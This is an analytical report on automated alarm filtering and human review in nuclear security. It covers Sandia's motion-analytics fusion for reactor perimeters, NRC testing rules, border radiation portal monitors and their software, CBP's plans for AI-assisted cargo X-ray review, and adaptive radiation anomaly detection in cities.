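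For the next trial, in February and March 2022, Sandia installed DMA along the Lake Michigan shoreline at the D.C. Cook plant. Over 61 hours, the radar produced thousands of nuisance alarms from weather, waves and wildlife. Russell reports that DMA removed all the weather and wave alarms but left more wildlife alarms than the Department of Energy allows. It met the detection requirement for every type of intruder except runners, for whom it "needed a faster sensor".

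Sandia ran a 15-day trial at the Waterford plant in Louisiana in August 2022, during the rainy season. The radar produced thousands of nuisance alarms from rain and hundreds from birds, while DMA produced none from rain and fewer than one a day from birds. Detection exceeded the requirement wherever the radar had a line of sight, so the result does not cover ground hidden from the radar.

In *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors*, Russell (2023) reports a test of a single detection zone that had no missed intruders and 20 nuisance alarms in 23.9 days, all of them also caused by animals. This makes sense because DMA recognises purposeful movement, and an animal can walk steadily toward the fence, whereas wind and rain produce scattered hits. An officer can usually tell a deer from a person at a glance. Blemel's plans include closer links with computer vision and target-classification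 software, which could take over part of that judgement.

Sandia later built a testbed that simulated the full perimeter of a small reactor. Russell's 2023 slides list 732 crossings, including straight, diagonal and corner approaches, while his 2026 slides give "over 576" for the same three kinds of test. The 2026 slides report that detection exceeded the Department of Energy's requirement. According to the 2023 slides, when two, three or four intruders approached at once, each one set off an alarm and one camera turned toward them. Sandia planned to add four cameras and ask plant operators and the NRC how much camera coverage they wanted for several intruders at once.

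The nuisance alarm result from this testbed is less firm. The radar produced roughly 10 million alarms over about 60 days, or 167,000 a day. Russell reports an "estimated" zero nuisance alarms for DMA on two batches of radar data, with about 1.2 million and 0.39 million points. If both batches came from the 60-day record, they make up about a sixth of it. The estimate is weaker evidence than a count of zero over the full 60 days.

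Sandia has also fused drone detectors, which shows the effect of fusion on detection more clearly. In 95 flights, three radars working alone detected 23%, 54% and 80% of drones, and a passive radio receiver detected 25%. Fused with the receiver, the radars detected 42%, 67% and 88%. Russell describes the improvement as "10% to 83%", but these are relative gains, with 83% being the rise from 23% to 42%. A rule that counts a detection by either sensor would give about 42%, 66% and 85% if the sensors were independent. Such a rule could therefore explain most of the added detection, but not the drop in nuisance alarms from 60, 509 and 33 a day to 2, 4 and 2, because it normally increases nuisance alarms.

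Less information is public about two other sites. In *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm*, Russell (2025) cites a January 2024 report on a pilot in a two-fence perimeter at the Monticello plant in Minnesota. Russell claims better detection and fewer nuisance alarms in every setting except water intakes, where results were still pending, but gives no figures for Monticello. A reduction in nuisance alarms also does not establish compliance, since D.C. Cook had fewer and still exceeded the limit for wildlife.

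For water intakes, Sandia is combining sonar with cameras and lidar, which measures distance with reflected light. *Detecting Waterborne Threats* (Pickrell, 2025) reports over 230 swim tests in fiscal year 2024 and a planned pilot at the Crane Clean Energy plant. The tests are also meant to help define performance measures for such systems. *Sandia and Aeva evaluate intrusion detection system* (Nuclear News, July 2025) reported that Sandia had finished its initial evaluation of a new lidar and would test it at a reactor site. Two months later, Russell's plan still described the water-intake results as incomplete.

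### What the counts prove

The lower bound given earlier for 30 detections in 30 trials, about 0.905, comes from a general formula. If testers make n independent crossings and the system detects all of them, the lower bound on detection probability at 95% confidence is:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

The desert trial's 35 detections for each type of intruder support a detection rate of about 92%. Supporting a rate of 95% would take 59 straight detections, and 99% would take 299. If the system missed one crossing, supporting 99% would take 473 trials.

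Combining the desert trial's 140 crossings raises the lower bound to about 98%, but only for an equal mix of the four types. If the system had a 92% chance of detecting one type and almost never missed the others, the average would also be about 98%. A plant needs to know how reliably the system detects the hardest type, so the separate bounds are more useful.

The formula also assumes that future intruders resemble the testers. Russell notes in the plan that people who weigh only 35 kilograms, the lightest intruder in the NRC's guidance, are hard to find, so the testers weigh more. In some tests, Sandia drags a 12-inch aluminium sphere across the zone in place of a crawling person. Russell estimates that the sphere reflects less radar than a crawler, which makes it a demanding test for radar, but it is not an equivalent test for a thermal camera, which responds to heat.

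A larger limitation is that testers cross the zone on planned paths, while a real intruder may study the system and adapt to it. Another 299 crossings on the same paths would narrow the statistical uncertainty but would not show how DMA performs against an intruder who adapts.

If nuisance alarms occur independently at a constant rate of r per day, the chance of seeing none in T days is e^(−rT). Setting this to 0.05 gives a highest plausible rate of about 3/T per day. The desert trial recorded no nuisance alarms in 28 hours, or 1.17 days, so the true rate could be as high as about 2.6 a day. For trials that did record nuisance alarms, the upper limit is the rate that would give a 5% chance of seeing that many or fewer.

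| Trial | Nuisance alarms after fusion | Upper limit on daily rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two-fence perimeter, 2015 | 1 in about 184 days | 0.026 |
| Desert site | 0 in 28 hours | 2.6 |
| D.C. Cook, weather and waves only | 0 in 61 hours | 1.2 |
| Waterford, rain only | 0 in 15 days | 0.2 |
| Single detection zone | 20 in 23.9 days | 1.2 |

Only the 2015 trial gives strong evidence of a very low total alarm rate. The single zone averaged 0.84 alarms a day, under the NRC's design goal of one, but the data do not rule out a true rate slightly above one. At Waterford, "fewer than one a day" means fewer than 15 bird alarms during the trial, but only a count of eight or fewer would show with 95% confidence that the true rate was below one a day.

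These limits are probably too favourable because nuisance alarms come in clusters. A storm or a flock of birds can cause many within an hour, and 28 hours in the desert may include only one kind of weather. Evans and colleagues therefore call for longer collection in different environments before anyone draws firm conclusions.

Even at the best rate, one nuisance alarm in six months, an unverified alarm is not trustworthy. If a site had one real intrusion per century, it would receive about 200 nuisance alarms for every real one at that rate, and about 30,000 at 0.84 a day. An officer can check one camera image a day in little time, so the better DMA filters out nuisance alarms, the less labour a plant saves by removing that check.

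### US rules for perimeter alarms

The NRC's rules for protecting commercial plants are in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Section 73.55 applies to all existing large plants. Section 73.100 covers plants licensed under the newer Part 53, which allows a wider range of reactor technologies. Horowitz analysed both sections for DMA in April 2026.

Regulatory Guide 5.44, Revision 3, explains how a plant can show that its perimeter alarm system is suitable. It recommends 90% detection at 95% confidence for a person weighing at least 35 kilograms who walks, runs, crawls, jumps or rolls across the perimeter. The NRC's definition of detection does not include assessment. A companion guide for Part 53 plants refers to Regulatory Guide 5.44.

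The guide offers two testing schedules. In one, the plant runs an operational test of every segment each week and a fuller performance test twice a year, which requires 30 detections in 30 attempts. In the other, it runs one performance test a week and needs 50 successes in 52 weeks. By itself, 50 out of 52 supports a detection probability of only about 88% at 95% confidence. However, the weekly tests focus on each segment's most vulnerable area and weather conditions, so average performance may be better.

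This system is hard to apply to DMA because the guide recommends dividing the perimeter into segments of at most 100 metres, each with its own alarm, while DMA can cover a site in every direction without segments. The traditional design in Sandia's cost comparison has 17 segments, so the goal of one nuisance alarm per zone per day allows 17 a day across the site. If the NRC treated a DMA site as a single zone, the goal would allow one. If it kept the segments and each produced 0.84 wildlife alarms a day, officers would have about 14 a day to check.

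Horowitz thinks the missing segments will very likely affect whether the NRC accepts DMA, although they are not legally required. Soil, sunlight and wind vary around a real site, so the plant would probably have to test each stretch separately.

For assessment, Revision 3 accepts either guards at fixed posts or fixed cameras that show the moment of detection and the period just before it. But DMA's steerable camera turns after the alarm, so there would be no footage of what came before unless the camera already faced the right way or another one covered the area.

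Horowitz concludes that a plant could use DMA for both detection and assessment, but may need exemptions from some rules or approval for alternative ways to meet them. Removing the isolation zone, the clear ground on either side of the perimeter barrier, would require an exemption. Depending on the design, rules on access points, vehicle barriers and searches might also cause problems, and keeping a single fence would avoid some of these problems. The listed exemptions mainly concern barriers and access, and none would let the software's decision replace the officer's judgement. Both accepted assessment methods still give a person something to see.

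A central sensor is also a possible single point of failure. Horowitz asks whether losing it could count as detection, and how officers would then determine where an attack was coming from. An alarm on loss of signal would reveal the failure but not restore coverage, so he also raises the need for redundant assessment.

In April 2026, Revision 4 of the guide had not yet been published. Horowitz quotes a draft that allows for new systems if the plant and a qualified independent organisation, such as a national laboratory, test their performance before the NRC considers them. Sandia is a national laboratory, but it helped develop DMA, so a test by another organisation would be more independent.

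### The vulnerability assessment

Sandia discussed its trial results with the NRC in July 2024. The NRC asked for a vulnerability assessment to find out whether DMA had unacceptable weaknesses that the earlier tests had missed. Russell's September 2025 plan describes how Sandia intended to carry out the assessment.

The plan calls for a new testbed on ungraded ground at Sandia, with radar, lidar and a thermal camera. Testers begin with walking, running and simulated crawling at 11 positions along a 100-metre line. These baseline tests check that the equipment works and are not meant to establish a detection probability. Even 11 detections in 11 attempts would show only that the probability is at least about 76%, at 95% confidence.

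Sandia's security specialists and DMA's developers then try to cross the zone undetected, and specialists from other agencies repeat the exercise. The plan lists NRC participation as essential and participation by other groups, including Department of Energy and Defense Department adversary teams, as desirable. Each time the testers succeed, the team must determine whether the weakness is in a sensor or in DMA. Fusion can hide a sensor's weakness if another sensor compensates for it, but a fault in the fusion software could affect all the sensors.

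This assessment covers physical intrusion only. Most of the DMA code was still under development and was written in Python, which suits rapid prototyping. To make it ready for cyber testing, Sandia planned to move it to a more robust language, such as C++ or Rust, and apply the federal Risk Management Framework, a standard process for choosing and checking security controls. Cyber testing is still needed to show how DMA would cope with false data inside the computer or an altered program, because the physical trials provide no evidence about either.

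Many of the results may remain restricted. Russell expected a report for controlled distribution, possibly with a classified appendix. A list of numbered tests marked "detected" or "not detected" would not be classified, but adding a description of each test could make it classified. The plan, sensor types and general procedure are public. In April 2026, Russell gave June as the completion date.

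Secrecy also complicates repairs. Management Sciences wrote the code, but its staff lack security clearances, so Sandia had to ask its classification office how they could fix a weakness whose description was classified. Any change to the software would also require new baseline tests, since a correction could reduce detection or let more nuisance alarms through. Moving the program to another language requires similar testing. Russell expects the commercial version in September 2028, and evidence from the Python prototype will apply to it only if tests show that the two behave alike.

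## Radiation portal monitors at borders

Software at a border crossing has to classify vehicles by the radiation they emit, and a good deal of ordinary cargo emits some. Movement does not help distinguish threats there, because every truck drives straight at the detector. At a plant's perimeter, software can filter out anything that does not move purposefully toward the fence.

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs the monitors at US ports. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 670 in December 2005. The fleet had grown to almost 1,400 by the time of GAO's *Radiation Portal Monitors* (2016), which found that nearly all of them worked and could last until at least 2030 with good maintenance. Sandia National Laboratories' *Redesigning radiation monitors at U.S. ports* reports that more than 1,400 are due for eventual replacement.

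### From the first alarm to the truck's release

A truck leaving a container terminal drives slowly between the two pillars of a radiation portal monitor. A typical monitor has four plastic gamma-ray detectors, gas-filled tubes that count neutrons, and sensors that register when a vehicle is present. The monitor records radiation coming from the truck and emits none itself.

If the monitor alarms, the truck goes to secondary inspection. Officers scan it again, and it cannot leave the port until they have determined that the source is harmless. Some of their handheld instruments measure gamma-ray energies well enough to identify the isotope. If the isotope is one found in cat litter and the truck's papers list cat litter, officers can usually conclude that the source is harmless.

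An officer who cannot resolve an alarm can ask a physicist. *Secondary Reachback* (Biethman, Clifford and colleagues, 2010) describes a programme through which radiation specialists at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories advised border officers. Sandia wrote software that turned records of earlier vehicles into "signatures" of threats and harmless loads, so that the specialists could compare a puzzling truck with similar ones. The specialists have the spectrum but cannot inspect the truck themselves, so they depend on the officer for all other information.

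According to a poster on the same programme, cat litter accounted for 34% of the loads that set off the monitors and medical isotopes for 16%. Abrasives and heat-resistant materials made up 8% each, scouring pads 6%, mica and potash 5% each, and granite and bathroom ceramics 4% each. These shares are at least sixteen years old, but GAO's 2016 report still lists ceramics, fertiliser and granite tile as common causes of alarms.

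A strongly radioactive vehicle can trigger the monitors in neighbouring lanes, an effect known as cross-talk, which Biethman and colleagues built a tool to study. Alarms in three adjacent lanes may therefore come from a single vehicle, and fusion software that treated them as independent evidence would make the common-cause error described earlier.

### Settings tuned to each monitor

The plastic in a portal monitor is cheap and sensitive, but a gamma ray usually leaves only part of its energy there, so the spectrum is a broad hump without the sharp peaks that would identify an isotope. The spectrum still contains some information. Mengesha and Cohen (2011), in *Anomaly Metrics to Differentiate Threat Sources From Benign Sources*, describe grouping 256 narrow energy channels into nine wider windows. Software can then compare the counts in those windows.

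In an invented example with two energy windows, the background produces 600 low-energy and 400 high-energy counts while a truck passes. A load of tile raises both counts by half, to 900 and 600. The total is then almost 16 standard deviations above background, so a monitor that uses only the total will certainly alarm. A monitor that subtracts 1.5 times the high-energy count from the low-energy count gets zero with or without the tile, so it does not alarm.

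If a different source adds 120 counts to the low window alone, the total rises by 3.8 standard deviations of the background. The subtraction rises by only 3.1, because it includes the random variation of the second window, multiplied by 1.5. Comparing windows therefore removes the tile alarm but makes this source slightly harder to detect at the same false alarm probability. The operator can recover the lost sensitivity by lowering the threshold, since the tile will no longer set off an alarm.

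Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) applied energy windows to CBP's monitors in a project it called revised operational settings. According to PNNL's *Radiation Detectors at U.S. Ports of Entry Now Operate More Effectively, Efficiently* (2016), most monitors had previously used universal settings that emphasised the total amount of radiation. PNNL analysed the behaviour of each monitor and the cargo passing through it, then calculated how several possible settings would perform. CBP chose one, and PNNL installed it at the monitor's annual calibration.

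Work began in April 2014. By January 2016 the new settings covered the 26 largest seaports, 16 land crossings and all mobile monitors. Alarms fell by an average of 78% at the seaports and 44% at the land crossings. PNNL says the change eliminated over 230,000 alarms and 57,000 hours of processing a year, or about 15 minutes per alarm, and freed more than 88 officers for other work.

PNNL does not give the total number of alarms, but its percentages allow a rough estimate. If the whole reduction had come from seaports, about 65,000 alarms a year would have remained at these sites, and if it had all come from land crossings, about 293,000. The true figure is probably between the two. Even the lower figure means about 180 inspections a day, which hardly ever find a smuggler.

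GAO found in 2016 that this was still too many at some busy ports. The department wanted to operate the monitors there remotely so that officers could do other work until one alarmed. An officer would still have investigated each alarm, so the aim was to save waiting time without removing verification.

Settings tuned to local cargo also depend on that cargo staying much the same. If a port starts importing a new kind of stone, it may get more nuisance alarms, which staff will notice, but they probably wouldn't notice a change that reduced detection. Sandia's replacement design includes diagnostics of each monitor's condition and collects data for developing better alarm software. The diagnostics can find a failing detector, but they can't detect a wrong threshold on a working one.

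### Software that separates the sources

Mengesha and Cohen went further than comparing pairs of windows. They used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of windows that vary most from one vehicle to the next. For one harmless source, the first combination alone described nearly 52% of the variation. They then measured how far each reading lay from the average harmless one, using the Mahalanobis distance:

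D² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the reading, μ is the average harmless reading, and S is a table of how much the values vary and how strongly they vary together. Suppose two windows usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A reading two standard deviations above average in both has a distance of about 2.1. If only one window is that high and the other is at its average, the distance is about 4.6, because harmless cargo rarely produces such a reading.

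The study found better separation of threats from harmless sources on simulated data, but judged that the method needed more work. The researchers had also planned to fuse the gamma-ray and neutron readings, but dropped the idea because they considered a significant neutron signal enough to treat a vehicle as a threat without statistical confirmation.

Spectral unmixing asks what mixture of known sources would produce the measured spectrum. The expected count in energy channel i is:

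yᵢ = bᵢ + sum, over sources j, of aᵢⱼ × xⱼ

In channel i, the background contributes bᵢ counts and source j puts in a share aᵢⱼ of its counts, where xⱼ is the amount of source j and cannot be negative. Suppose granite puts 60% of its counts into a low-energy window and 40% into a high one, while a medical tracer puts in 90% and 10%. A truck that gives 690 low and 310 high counts above background fits 700 counts from granite and 300 from the tracer, which suggests that the truck is carrying stone and the driver was recently a hospital patient. Random variation in the measured counts makes the tracer estimate uncertain by about 50 counts either way.

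*Catching nuclear smugglers* (McAlpine, 2020) describes an unmixing algorithm from the University of Michigan and its partners. The researchers trained it on measured data, some from tests at a European Commission laboratory in Ispra, Italy. They designed it to run fast enough for border use, work with cheap plastic-type detectors and pick out weak signals against a high background. They hoped it would reduce false alarms, but McAlpine gives no detection probability or false alarm rate.

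Unmixing can only use the spectra in its library. Fotion (2016), in *Optimizing the Performance of Radionuclide Identification Software*, tested what happens when a library shrinks, using a Livermore program called the Radionuclide Analysis Kit. She generated about 100 deliberately difficult spectra for each of 82 isotopes, then removed the rarest isotopes from the program's library in stages. Her measure was the F-score, which combines precision (the share of identifications that are correct) with recall (the share of isotopes present that the program finds):

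F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Her published scores imply a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 0.74 with the full library. Removing the rarest group from the library lowered recall to about 0.67 and barely changed precision, so the program missed more and its answers were no more reliable.

In this formula, a β above 1 favours recall. Fotion reverses this and suggests 0.5 for an operator who wants nothing harmful to get past. Her tests used several values, so the error does not affect her conclusion, but a developer who tuned border software on that advice would accept more missed threats in return for fewer searches.

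### ERNIE

Lawrence Livermore's Enhanced Radiological Nuclear Inspection and Evaluation tool, or ERNIE, applies machine learning to the portal monitor's own data. The laboratory developed it with partners that included Carnegie Mellon University and PNNL. ERNIE followed joint work that included *Data fusion for radiation alarm adjudication* (Labov, Pivovaroff and colleagues, 2010) and *Enhanced threat detection using machine learning data fusion analysis* (Labov, Nelson and colleagues, 2012).

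*User Interface Design and Development for the Enhanced Radiological Nuclear Inspection* (Dueno Ortiz, Jacomb-Hood and colleagues, 2013) describes a four-step design. The portal takes measurements, software extracts features from them, a trained model evaluates the features, and the officer sees a recommended action. One plot shows gamma-ray counts by position as well as by time. This profile could help distinguish a radioactive driver from a radioactive load, since a driver produces a narrow bump near the front and a container of tile produces a long plateau.

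ERNIE is a decision-support tool. When it finds a possible threat, it shows the officer the plots behind its recommendation, and the officer decides. The interface went through at least 12 revisions to address the concerns of the agencies involved, which suggests that much of the work was in explaining the results.

In 2016, ERNIE was at the port of Tacoma in Washington state. Fotion writes that it was "merely collecting data in silence" to improve the software and had no part in inspections. This is a sensible way to start, because the software's mistakes do not affect inspections and the developers can count how often it would have stopped a harmless truck. However, they cannot measure how often it would have caught a threat unless one happens to pass or they add threat signals to the recordings.

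Fotion describes the goal as reducing false positives without increasing false negatives. Neither her report nor the one by Dueno Ortiz and colleagues gives ERNIE's detection probability or nuisance alarm rate, so neither can be used to compare ERNIE with PNNL's much simpler settings.

### Fewer alarms and equal detection

PNNL states that the revised settings improved threat detection as well as reducing alarms. This is plausible because energy windows can reveal a source that barely changes the total count. But the announcement gives before-and-after figures only for alarms, and does not specify which threats PNNL tested, how it tested them or how detection changed for each.

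Real cases are too rare to settle the question, and testers can drive real sources through a monitor only a limited number of times, so most of the evidence has to come from calculated threat signals. Mengesha and Cohen simulated threat signals, including those from uranium and plutonium, for a portal modelled on measurements from the New York Container Terminal.

Testing the old and new settings with the same threat signals added to the same truck recordings makes the comparison fairly sensitive, because only the cases where the settings disagree matter. Suppose that, in 10,000 test cases, the new settings catch 150 threats the old ones missed and miss 120 that the old ones caught. The net gain is 30, with a standard error of √(150 + 120), or about 16, so it could still be chance. Each material also needs its own count, as each type of intruder did in the perimeter trials.

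The Advanced Spectroscopic Portal, an earlier attempt at a better monitor, shows how improving detection and reducing innocent alarms can conflict. It was meant to identify isotopes at the first scan. In 2009, GAO reported that the department's criteria for buying it required only a marginal improvement in detecting certain weapons-usable materials, but a large reduction in innocent alarms. GAO wanted computer simulations of the portal's capabilities before full deployment, and a comparison with existing monitors working at their full potential.

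Later that year, the new portals produced false alarms for nuclear material, which are especially disruptive because CBP must take extra security precautions in response. The department planned to make the portals less sensitive to nuclear material. GAO pointed out that this would reduce the portals' already marginal advantage in detection, and that improving the existing monitors might achieve as much.

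In 2016 the department was planning for 99% fewer nuisance alarms, but GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022) reports that the next round of replacement monitors had higher nuisance alarm rates in testing than the monitors already in use. According to HSToday, the department had planned to deploy 216 of the new monitors, more than three years late. It has since dropped a second phase of purchases while continuing the first. The programme has moved to CBP, whose budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $21 million for a limited number of monitors, according to the consultancy CT Strategies.

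### Officers looking for rare threats

People also do worse when threats are rare, so relying on the officer has its own risk even if the evidence for the software is thin. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

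With a 30% miss rate, the reviewed system in the opening example would catch 69% of threats, compared with 90% for the system without review.

Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff challenged this result in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). They suspected that people had grown used to answering "no" and were pressing the button too quickly. When participants could correct their last answer, they caught many of their own mistakes. Wolfe's group then tried the same remedy with more complex images resembling baggage X-rays, and reported in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (2009) that it did not remove the effect. Hasty answers seem to explain much of the problem in simple displays but less of it in images like those customs officers read.

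Further experiments by the same group, published in 2007, suggest that people can still tell targets from harmless objects but demand more evidence before answering "yes". Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback lowered this threshold again. The group later tested 125 newly trained US airport screeners, who also detected more threats when threats were common and did better on rare ones after such a burst. Because these were new screeners in a test, the study provides little evidence about how long the benefit lasts on the job.

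People also tend to miss more signals as a watch goes on. In an experiment Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people spent two hours watching a pointer move in steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second.

These findings apply better to X-ray images than to portal alarms. A portal alarm alerts the officer that something is there, and the second measurement does not depend on attention in the way that spotting a shape does. The raised threshold probably does carry over, because an officer who has cleared a thousand loads of tile and cat litter has good reason to expect the next load to be harmless too.

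Covert tests come closest to measuring this directly. In a GAO test in December 2005, two teams of investigators drove radioactive sources across the northern and southern US borders. The monitors alarmed both times, and officers stopped and inspected both vehicles. The officers then accepted counterfeit documents and let the investigators in, so neither alarm led to a confirmed detection. Two trials are too few to estimate the usual rate, but they show that screening can fail after the alarm, where better fusion would not have helped.

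CBP also runs its own covert tests. In 2014, GAO reported 144 operations at 86 locations over eight fiscal years, with success rates that varied by type of facility. That is about 18 tests a year across airports, seaports and land crossings, too few to measure how officers at any one port perform.

### AI for cargo images

CBP's current interest in AI centres on X-ray scanners rather than radiation portal monitors. Sabatino (2026), in *Smarter Borders, Safer Nation*, told Congress that CBP had 405 large scanners and had used them on more than 17 million vehicles, rail cars and sea containers in fiscal year 2025. She lists finds of narcotics, undeclared cash and hidden passengers, but no nuclear material.

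Older scanners mostly examine vehicles that an officer has already picked out. Newer drive-through scanners scan vehicles before they reach the inspection booth and send the images to a command centre, where officers look for anomalies. If officers spent one minute reviewing each scan, an illustrative figure, 17 million scans a year would take about 780 hours of their time a day.

CBP does not have enough officers for this. GAO's *Land Port Inspections* (2025) reports that all four field offices it visited that had the new scanners sometimes lacked the staff to use them fully, and some scanners sat idle because there were too few people to read the images. *Border Security* (Benedict, 2026) adds that CBP was considering moving the work to regional centres. FedScoop's *CBP advancing use of scanning tech as ICE pulls some staffers away* reports that CBP was scanning 13% of passenger vehicles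 and 37% of commercial vehicles by January 2026. Its targets for the southwest border were 40% and 70% by the end of September.

Very few of the images contain anything worth finding. Officers reading scans from the new drive-through systems referred about 43,000 vehicles for further inspection in fiscal year 2024, and CBP says those systems contributed to 82 seizures in the twelve months to May 2025. The periods overlap only partly, but the figures suggest about one seizure for every 500 referrals. For passenger vehicles, GAO's traffic figures imply roughly 6 million scans a year at the southwest border, and the new systems contributed to 48 seizures. Even allowing for scans made by older machines, roughly one image in 100,000 was followed by a seizure, about a thousand times rarer than the rarest targets in the 2005 experiment.

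On 29 April 2026, CBP asked industry for information about AI that could help, in a request the Office of Senator Hassan (2026) cites as "Artificial Intelligence for Image Adjudication". Washington Technology's *CBP seeks AI solutions to keep pace with rising volumes* (2026) reports that CBP wants algorithms, with performance figures, to find anomalies, altered vehicles and contraband, and to check cargo against its paperwork. The algorithms must fit into CBP's own data systems. CBP has already had to remove one set of trial scanners from a Texas crossing because equipment from two vendors would not work together.

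The notice calls for a human in the loop. According to MeriTalk's *CBP Seeks AI/ML Tools to Speed Border Image Analysis*, CBP is interested in tools that highlight parts of an image and give it a risk score for an officer to review, so the officer would still decide, at least on paper. The request only gathers information and does not commit CBP to a purchase. It lists narcotics, weapons and cash among the contraband, but not nuclear material.

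How much the officer decides will depend on what CBP does with low-scoring images. If officers still look at every image, the software may help them look in the right place, but it saves little labour. Sabatino told Congress that the purpose of AI was to reduce manual image analysis. The largest savings would come from not showing officers the low-scoring images, and the software would then make the final decision on the X-ray images of most vehicles.

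Such a filter could make the officer's task easier. If it passed on 1% of harmless images and 95% of those with contraband, the share of images containing contraband would rise from one in 100,000 to about one in 1,000. Contraband would still be rarer than in the laboratory experiments. The 5% of contraband images that the filter discarded would go unnoticed unless CBP sampled the discarded images.

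CBP's official performance measures would not reveal such losses, because they track whether the scanners are running, not whether the software or the officers reading the images miss anything. GAO had criticised CBP for not defining two of its three key measures, on inspecting high-risk cargo and examining targeted shipments. By January 2026, CBP had replaced those two with average downtime and average time between failures, and kept the third, the share of time the scanners are available. GAO accepted the change and closed its recommendation.

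The scanners can also interfere with nearby radiation monitors, which limits where CBP can put the scanners. The department tested a remedy at a factory in December 2025 and plans to try it at a large southwest port by the end of 2026. If it works, CBP expects to start installing it in 2028. Until then, fusion software at some crossings would have radiation readings but no X-ray image from the same lane.

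## Detector networks and mobile search in cities

Search teams in cities look for lost or stolen radioactive sources, including material for a "dirty bomb", which spreads contamination. They use detectors carried by staff or mounted on vehicles and traffic poles. Unlike a truck at a border crossing, a car in a city may pass a single detector at traffic speed and be gone within seconds.

### Few counts and many patients

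A moving source gives a detector little to count. Suppose a car drives past in a straight line at speed v, and its closest distance to the detector is d. Gamma rays spread out with the square of the distance, so adding up the count rate over the whole pass gives a total proportional to 1/(d × v). The useful part of the pass lasts for a time proportional to d/v, and the detector collects background throughout. Engineers compare the two with a signal-to-noise ratio:

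SNR = source counts / √(source counts + background counts)

For a weak source, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to d^(−3/2) × v^(−1/2), where d is the distance between source and detector at closest approach and v is their relative speed. Doubling the distance divides the ratio by 2.8, while doubling the speed divides it by 1.4. Rofors, Abgrall and colleagues (2024), in *Simulations of Sparse Static Detector Networks for City-Scale Radiological/Nuclear Detection*, also found that distance matters more than speed.

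Background radiation also varies from street to street as a vehicle carries a detector through a city, because brick, concrete and stone contain different amounts of natural potassium, uranium and thorium. Rain changes the background even for a detector fixed to a pole, by washing the decay products of radon gas out of the air and onto the ground.

Hoteling, Moore and colleagues (2021), in *An analysis of gamma-ray data collected at traffic intersections in Northern Virginia*, measured how often harmless radioactive sources pass roadside detectors. They mounted 19 detectors on traffic signals and ran this network, NOVArray, from July 2018 to October 2019. After removing instrument faults, they counted 48,974 anomalies, or nearly seven per sensor per day. Their software labelled 90% of these as technetium-99m, iodine-131 or fluorine-18, which were mainly medical, or as caesium-137, which construction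 firms use in density gauges.

At that rate, 19 sensors produce about 130 anomalies a day. If each took 15 minutes to resolve, as PNNL's figures suggest for a portal alarm, resolving them all would take about 33 staff hours a day. More sensitive detectors would increase the workload because they would detect more patients.

Analysts who reviewed the anomalies also found that about 40% of those in the first 30 days were sudden drops in the count rate caused by instrument errors. The team then used clustering software to remove similar events, and a later firmware update fixed the problem.

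### A background model that keeps learning

Jones, Bandstra and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time, Adaptive Radiological Anomaly Detection and Isotope Identification Using Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, describe software that learns the local background while it searches. Like spectral unmixing, non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) treats each spectrum as a mixture, but it works out the component patterns from the data instead of taking them from a library. The program puts the spectra in a table X, with one row per second and one column per energy band, and looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to it:

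X ≈ A × V

Each row of table V is a background pattern, and table A gives the amount of each pattern in each spectrum. Neither table may contain negative numbers. The program finds the tables that make the measured counts most probable, given the random variation expected in counting. Three patterns are usually enough for a moving detector.

To score a new spectrum, the program fits it with the background patterns alone, then again with the known spectrum, or template, of one isotope added. Each fit has a misfit L, which is smaller when the fit is better. The score is:

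score = 2 × (L for background alone − L for background plus isotope)

The program repeats this for every isotope in its library. If the highest score exceeds the threshold, the program declares an alarm and reports the isotope with that score. In one example with caesium-137, the score was 36.8 and the threshold was 21.6.

Statistical theory predicts that background alone would exceed a threshold of 21.6 with a chance of about 1.7 in a million for each isotope in each spectrum. With one spectrum a second and 21 isotopes, treated as independent, this gives about one false alarm every eight hours, a common target for search work.

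The program keeps the most recent hour of spectra that caused no alarm and fits new background patterns to them every ten minutes. The fitting takes about 20 seconds, and the program uses the old patterns until the new ones are ready. Several copies of the program also analyse longer stretches of data, up to ten seconds, because a slow or distant source produces a longer signal.

When a vehicle carrying a detector has stood still for an hour, the program's background model becomes very simple, which would cause a burst of false alarms once the vehicle drove off. The program therefore keeps earlier, more complex models in memory and switches to one of them if it fits a new spectrum better than any isotope does.

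Natural radioactivity needs separate treatment because it closely resembles background. Jones and colleagues add a penalty that makes the program more likely to use its background patterns than a similar isotope template. The penalty reduces false alarms but makes the program less sensitive to natural materials such as radium.

### Simulated and real tests

The test data simulate a detector moving through a city past 21 kinds of source, including medical isotopes, industrial sources, uranium and plutonium. At one false alarm per eight hours, adaptive non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) detected more sources than four older methods. The researchers also measured the signal-to-noise ratio at which each method detected half the sources, with one false alarm per hour. A lower ratio means the method can detect weaker sources.

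| Simulated source | Adaptive NMF | NMF with a fixed background | NSCRAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt-60 | 3.53 | 4.62 | 7.85 |
| Americium-241 | 5.47 | 7.70 | 9.00 |

NSCRAD, a method already used in the field, compares counts in broad energy windows and continually updates its background estimate. The adaptive program could detect a cobalt-60 source roughly a quarter weaker than the fixed one could.

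The team then tested the methods on recordings of real sources from vehicle-mounted detectors, using four sources at six distances, with eight passes at each distance, and again allowing one false alarm per hour. Adaptive NMF detected sources at greater distances than the other methods did, except for natural sources such as radium-226, on which it did worse. Eight passes are enough to compare methods on the same recordings, but even detecting the source on all eight would show only that the detection probability is at least about 69%, at 95% confidence.

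One false alarm per hour is also a high rate when no person reviews the alarms. A network of 13 detectors, each producing one false alarm per hour, would trigger 312 unnecessary responses a day, and the stricter target of one per eight hours would still result in 39 a day.

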